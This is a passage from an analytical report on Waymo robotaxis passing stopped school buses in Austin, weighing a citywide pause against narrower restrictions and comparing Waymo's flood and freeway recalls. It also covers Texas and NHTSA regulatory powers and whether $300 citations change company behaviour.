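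Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, told ABC News that people should not expect perfection. But Good Morning America also quotes him as saying "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars have to follow the rules of the road. That concession weakens any defense of Waymo's refusal based only on the cars' crash record. The district repeated its request in January 2026, after more violations, and told Education Week (2026) that it was still exploring "any and all legal recourse available".

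The district's condition for ending the pause was unrealistic, because no test can guarantee that a car will never break a law. A workable pause needs a condition that the company can meet and an outsider can check, such as a set number of supervised encounters without a violation.

### Koopman's case for a restriction

Koopman bases his argument on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a company has designed its system to drive. He says Waymo should have realized early on that its ODD included stopped school buses but its cars were mishandling them, and should then have removed them from the ODD until it had a better design. The cars would avoid stopped buses as far as possible, and a car that met one anyway would shut down safely.

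This argument does not depend on knowing why the cars fail. That was an advantage in November 2025, because the violations may have had several causes and Waymo had publicly explained only one. The argument also does not depend on a child having been hit. Koopman compares Waymo to a motorist who contests a ticket by saying he has passed dozens of school buses without hitting a child yet.

If the argument applied wherever a robotaxi might make a mistake, the robotaxi would have nowhere to drive, because every driver sometimes makes mistakes in every kind of traffic. Koopman limits it to clear-cut situations that a careful and competent human would handle safely. A stopped school bus is one of these, and the district had recorded 19 violations by November 20, too many to dismiss as isolated mistakes.

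### The safety cost of a citywide pause

The main argument against a pause is that many people would ride with human drivers instead. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate.

By a rough calculation, pausing Waymo's cars in Austin during the district's hours in the second half of 2025 would have led to about one more injury crash every five weeks, if humans had driven all the missing miles. Waymo's cars drove about 285,000 miles a week there. The district's hours cover about 41 of the 168 hours in a week, so a pause would have removed about 70,000 miles a week if the cars drove evenly around the clock. Waymo's figures for Austin are 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.25 for human drivers, a difference of about 0.19 crashes a week over those 70,000 miles.

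The pause would also have prevented fewer illegal passes than the district's count suggests, because the replacement drivers would have committed some too. Waymo's cars averaged about 1.3 citations a week up to mid-January, and human drivers would have received roughly 0.65 over the same distance, so the pause would have prevented a net of about 0.65 passes a week. Almost one in three of those passes would have had to injure someone for the pause to prevent as many injuries as it caused.

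Many riders might instead have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. If human drivers had replaced only half of the missing miles, the pause would have added about 0.08 injury crashes a week and prevented about one illegal pass, so it would have broken even if about one in every 13 passes caused an injury. That is still far above any plausible risk, given how rarely illegal passes injure a child. But if human drivers had replaced less than about 16% of the miles, the pause would have reduced injuries even without counting the prevented passes, because there would have been less driving. The calculation counts all injuries equally, although a car that hits a child at a bus stop may do much more harm than the average injury crash.

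Better data could change this result. Waymo's crash rate on Austin's streets during school bus hours would be more useful than its all-day average, and a survey could show how riders would travel without Waymo. The company would also need to disclose how often its cars passed stopped buses under each software version, and how close children were each time. The case for some restriction would be strong if the cars still passed one in 700 of the stopped buses they encountered, the rough estimate for autumn 2025, and weak if they passed fewer than one in 10,000.

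The case for restricting the cars in Austin is weaker than it was in November 2025, if Waymo is right that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. A lack of citations is much less reassuring in cities with few stop-arm cameras.

Part of Koopman's objection holds even if robotaxis reduce crashes overall. Children at a bus stop bear the risk of an illegal pass and get nothing from the ride, and the law does not let a driver trade their safety for fewer crashes elsewhere. But Waymo could have followed that rule and still done most of its driving, because a car spends only a small part of its day near a stopped school bus.

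### Narrower restrictions

Koopman suggests several ways for robotaxis to avoid school buses without shutting down the service for eight hours a day. How useful they are depends on which part of the system fails.

| Measure | Errors it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid scheduled stops at scheduled times | All of them, if the car never meets the bus | Buses run late or change route |
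| Avoid buses using live tracking data | All of them, if the car never meets the bus | The district has to share the data, and the signal can fail |
| Treat every stopped school bus as loading | Misread signals and wrong answers about them from remote workers | The car still has to recognize the bus and stay stopped |
| Put safety drivers in the cars | Any error the driver catches in time | High cost and late reactions |

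The quickest first step would have been to use school bus timetables. Koopman notes that school districts publish their stops with estimated times, so Waymo could have blocked those streets on its maps for a few minutes around each scheduled stop. A ten-minute margin would cover many late buses, but not field trips or sudden detours, and public lists may omit stops for students with special needs.

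Live tracking handles delays better than a timetable, but the Austin district's bus-tracking app may not provide a data feed that a robotaxi company can use. The district would also have good reason to control access, because the data reveals where children are waiting. If the feed failed, the cars could fall back on the timetable.

Treating every stopped school bus as loading would help when a car meets a bus despite these precautions. On East Oltorf Street, this rule would have made the question about active signals unnecessary if the car had recognized the bus. The rule should apply only where the law would require a stop if the signals were on, so that a car does not stop for a bus on the other side of a divided highway. Cars would sometimes wait behind parked buses, especially outside schools, and would need a way to leave safely.

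Putting a safety driver in each of Waymo's roughly 200 Austin cars during the district's hours would take more than 1,600 staff hours per school day. It would make more sense to put specialists in a small number of cars that seek out school buses while the driverless cars avoid them. Waymo needs some cars to keep encountering buses so that it can collect the evidence to lift the restriction.

The best response in November 2025 would have been to avoid scheduled school bus stops immediately, add bus tracking data when the district could provide it, and assume that any stopped bus the robotaxis still encountered was loading. Waymo could have offered this plan when it rejected the full pause.

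### Waymo's restrictions in 2026

Waymo restricted its cars much faster when they had trouble with floods and freeway construction. In its flooded-road recall, 26E026, the company told NHTSA that on April 20, 2026, an empty car met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected it, and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to further limit when and where its cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

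The freeway recall, 26E035, began with six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo told NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee began meeting about them on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and dealt with the root causes.

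| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in Waymo's filing | September 22, 2025 | April 20, 2026 | April 11, 2026 |
| First restriction on driving | None listed | April 20, 2026 | On or soon after April 20, 2026 |
| Recalled systems | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Final remedy on every car | November 17, 2025 | Still in development on May 6, 2026 | June 29, 2026 |

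These restrictions are close to what Koopman wanted for school buses. Waymo said in the flood filing that it had changed the "approved scope of operation" of its driving system as an interim remedy. On June 17, NHTSA likewise described the freeway restriction as a temporary measure until the software remedy was ready.

One flooded road led to a restriction and 19 school bus violations in Austin did not, so the number of incidents does not explain the difference. The kind of fault does not explain it either, because the software had its priorities wrong in both the school bus and freeway cases. Waymo attributed the school bus violations to cars that moved to get out of another vehicle's way, and the freeway incidents partly to cars that put avoiding other hazards first.

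Cost is a more likely explanation. Floods are occasional, and a car that cannot use the freeway can still carry passengers on other streets, but the district's demand would have stopped the whole Austin service through both rush hours. The danger also differs, because deep water can make a car lose control, whereas Waymo could argue that its cars would still brake for a child. Or the company may have become more cautious after months of federal scrutiny. None of these reasons explains why Waymo did not at least block streets near scheduled bus stops, which would have been much like its flood restriction.

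The freeway case also shows that lifting a restriction just because a repair has been installed can bring back the same danger. Waymo says it kept its first restriction until it had made the operational changes, yet its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area a month after the Phoenix events. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, and Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes that autumn.

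### Who could have ordered a pause

Neither the school district nor the city could order Waymo's cars off the road. Texas barred cities from regulating driverless vehicles in 2017, which supporters said the industry needed in order to grow. *S.B. No. 2807*, the 2025 law that now governs these vehicles, still forbids any "political subdivision" to regulate their operation, a term that normally includes both cities and school districts. Local police can enforce traffic law, and the law directs them to send citations to the vehicle's owner or, under the new system, to the company that holds the state authorization.

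The district could have asked a court for an order, arguing that Waymo's cars did not meet Texas's requirement that a driverless car be capable of obeying traffic law. Waymo could have answered that its cars were capable of stopping for school buses because they stopped for most of them.

When the district made its demand, companies did not yet need a state authorization, so Texas had none to suspend. The 2025 law took effect that September, but the requirement to hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began on May 28, 2026, according to the department's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department can now suspend or revoke an authorization, or restrict a company's driving, and anyone can file a complaint. A restriction during school bus hours would give the district most of what it wanted.

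The department can use this power only if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. The statute defines endangerment as driving that has caused serious bodily injury or is "likely" to, but TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) tells police that the department may act when driving "could" cause such an injury. The difference could decide a school bus case. Any illegal pass could seriously injure a child, but very few do, so Waymo would have a good argument that serious injury was not "likely".

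The process is also slow, as TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains:

1. The department notifies the company and gives it time to correct the problem.
2. If the company does not certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the decision takes effect only when it becomes final.
4. The company can then request a hearing, and the restriction ends automatically if the state does not hold one in time.

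The certification must explain the correction, but the law does not require test results from an independent assessor. In November 2025, Waymo could have certified in good faith that its update had fixed the problem. The department could still have argued that the problem remained, because the law also requires the company to ensure the problem is corrected. The department can suspend an authorization immediately for missing paperwork. A similar power to impose a short, limited restriction after repeated violations near children would be sensible.

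NHTSA could order a recall after its own formal process, but a recall does not by itself take cars off the road. The agency influenced Waymo most clearly through the pressure of an open investigation. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had grounded or restricted any cars after each school bus incident, why, and what it had done before returning them to service. The agency can compare those answers with what Waymo did about floods and freeways.

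California has acted more directly on freeways, where the state's motor vehicle department decides whether Waymo can return. In Atlanta, the precaution falls to school bus drivers. Education Week reports that the school system has urged them to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

### Whether a $300 citation can change a company's behavior

The 26 known Austin violations would cost Waymo $7,800 at $300 each. A pause would have cost much more. Waymo's worldwide figures work out to about 19 rides per car per day. If Austin's 200 cars matched that average and their rides were spread evenly over the day, about 1,300 rides would fall within the district's hours. At an assumed fare of $20, each school day of the pause would have cost about $26,000 in fares.

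At the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, each fine would have to be about $86,000 to cost Waymo as much as the lost fares. The real figure would be lower, because some riders would travel at other times and idle cars cost less to run, but it would still be far above $300.

A much smaller fine could still encourage a narrower restriction. If avoiding scheduled stops cost Waymo only 1% of its fares during those hours, avoiding fines of about $860 per violation would make up for the loss. That amount is within the $500 to $1,250 range Texas law sets for a first offense.

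Pickford complained to The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning" from their tickets. A ticket affects how the cars drive only if Waymo's engineers investigate the violation and change the software.

The citations probably had more effect as evidence than as fines. They gave the district dates and video it could send to NHTSA, and Waymo used citations in its own account of the defect.

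Koopman points out that human drivers also get penalty points and may eventually lose their licenses. Texas could create an equivalent now that Waymo needs a state authorization. For example, after three confirmed school bus violations in a city within a month, the state could require Waymo to keep its cars away from scheduled stops there until it passed an independent test. That would cost Waymo more than the tickets and reduce the danger while engineers worked on the repair.
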